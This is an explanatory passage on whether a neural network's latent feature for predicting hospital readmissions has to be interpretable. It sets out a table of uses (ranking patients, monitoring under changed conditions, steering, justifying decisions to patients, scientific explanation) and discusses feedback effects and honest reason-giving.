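Whether a feature has to be readable depends on what people want to do with it. The hospital latent could serve several purposes that make quite different demands:

| Use | What the feature has to do | Can it be unreadable? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which patients to phone first | Predict well for patients like those in the test | Yes, if the hospital keeps checking the results |
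| Warning about patients after the wards change their notes | Keep predicting under the new conditions, or show when it has stopped | Only with tests under those conditions |
| Changing the network's estimates | Have the intended effect and few others | Yes, if people check the output |
| Justifying a decision to a patient | Supply a true and relevant reason | No |
| Explaining why patients return | Correspond to something that scientists can study in patients | Only as a starting point |

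Ranking is the least demanding use, since the hospital has to choose somehow and can compare the latent with its present method. But the problem from the asthma case can still arise. If nurses phone the highest-ranked patients and the calls work, fewer of those patients will return, and the latent will seem to have become less accurate. A new model trained on the later records might then rate such patients as low-risk. To avoid this, the hospital could phone patients from a randomly chosen half of the list and compare the two halves.

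Monitoring is harder because conditions change, sometimes without anyone noticing. A second network can estimate how reliable each prediction is, as PolarBERT's uncertainty head does, but it learns from past cases and may miss the same change. An explanation that an algorithm can check without a human reader might one day give better warning. Until then, a hospital that cannot interpret the latent needs to keep collecting outcomes and stop relying on the latent when its predictions no longer match them. This is reasonable if mistakes are discovered within weeks and do little harm, but not if the first mistake could be disastrous.

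People who steer a network can usually see whether they got the output they wanted, so a description of the latent matters less. It matters more when they steer to learn about the network, as in the audit of Claude.

A patient who asks why the hospital won't discharge her needs a reason she can dispute. If her doctors say "Your notes activate a latent that has been right before," she learns how accurate the system is, but she can't point out a mistake about her case. The doctors might be tempted to offer a plausible reason, such as frailty, without knowing whether the latent tracks it. That would be worse than admitting they don't know, because she would be disputing a reason that may have played no part in the decision.

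Scientists can already claim that an unreadable latent predicts which patients return, and others can test this claim on new patients. To explain why patients return, scientists need to identify something about them that others can measure without running the network. If the latent keeps predicting well in new hospitals, that would be a good reason to look for such a property.
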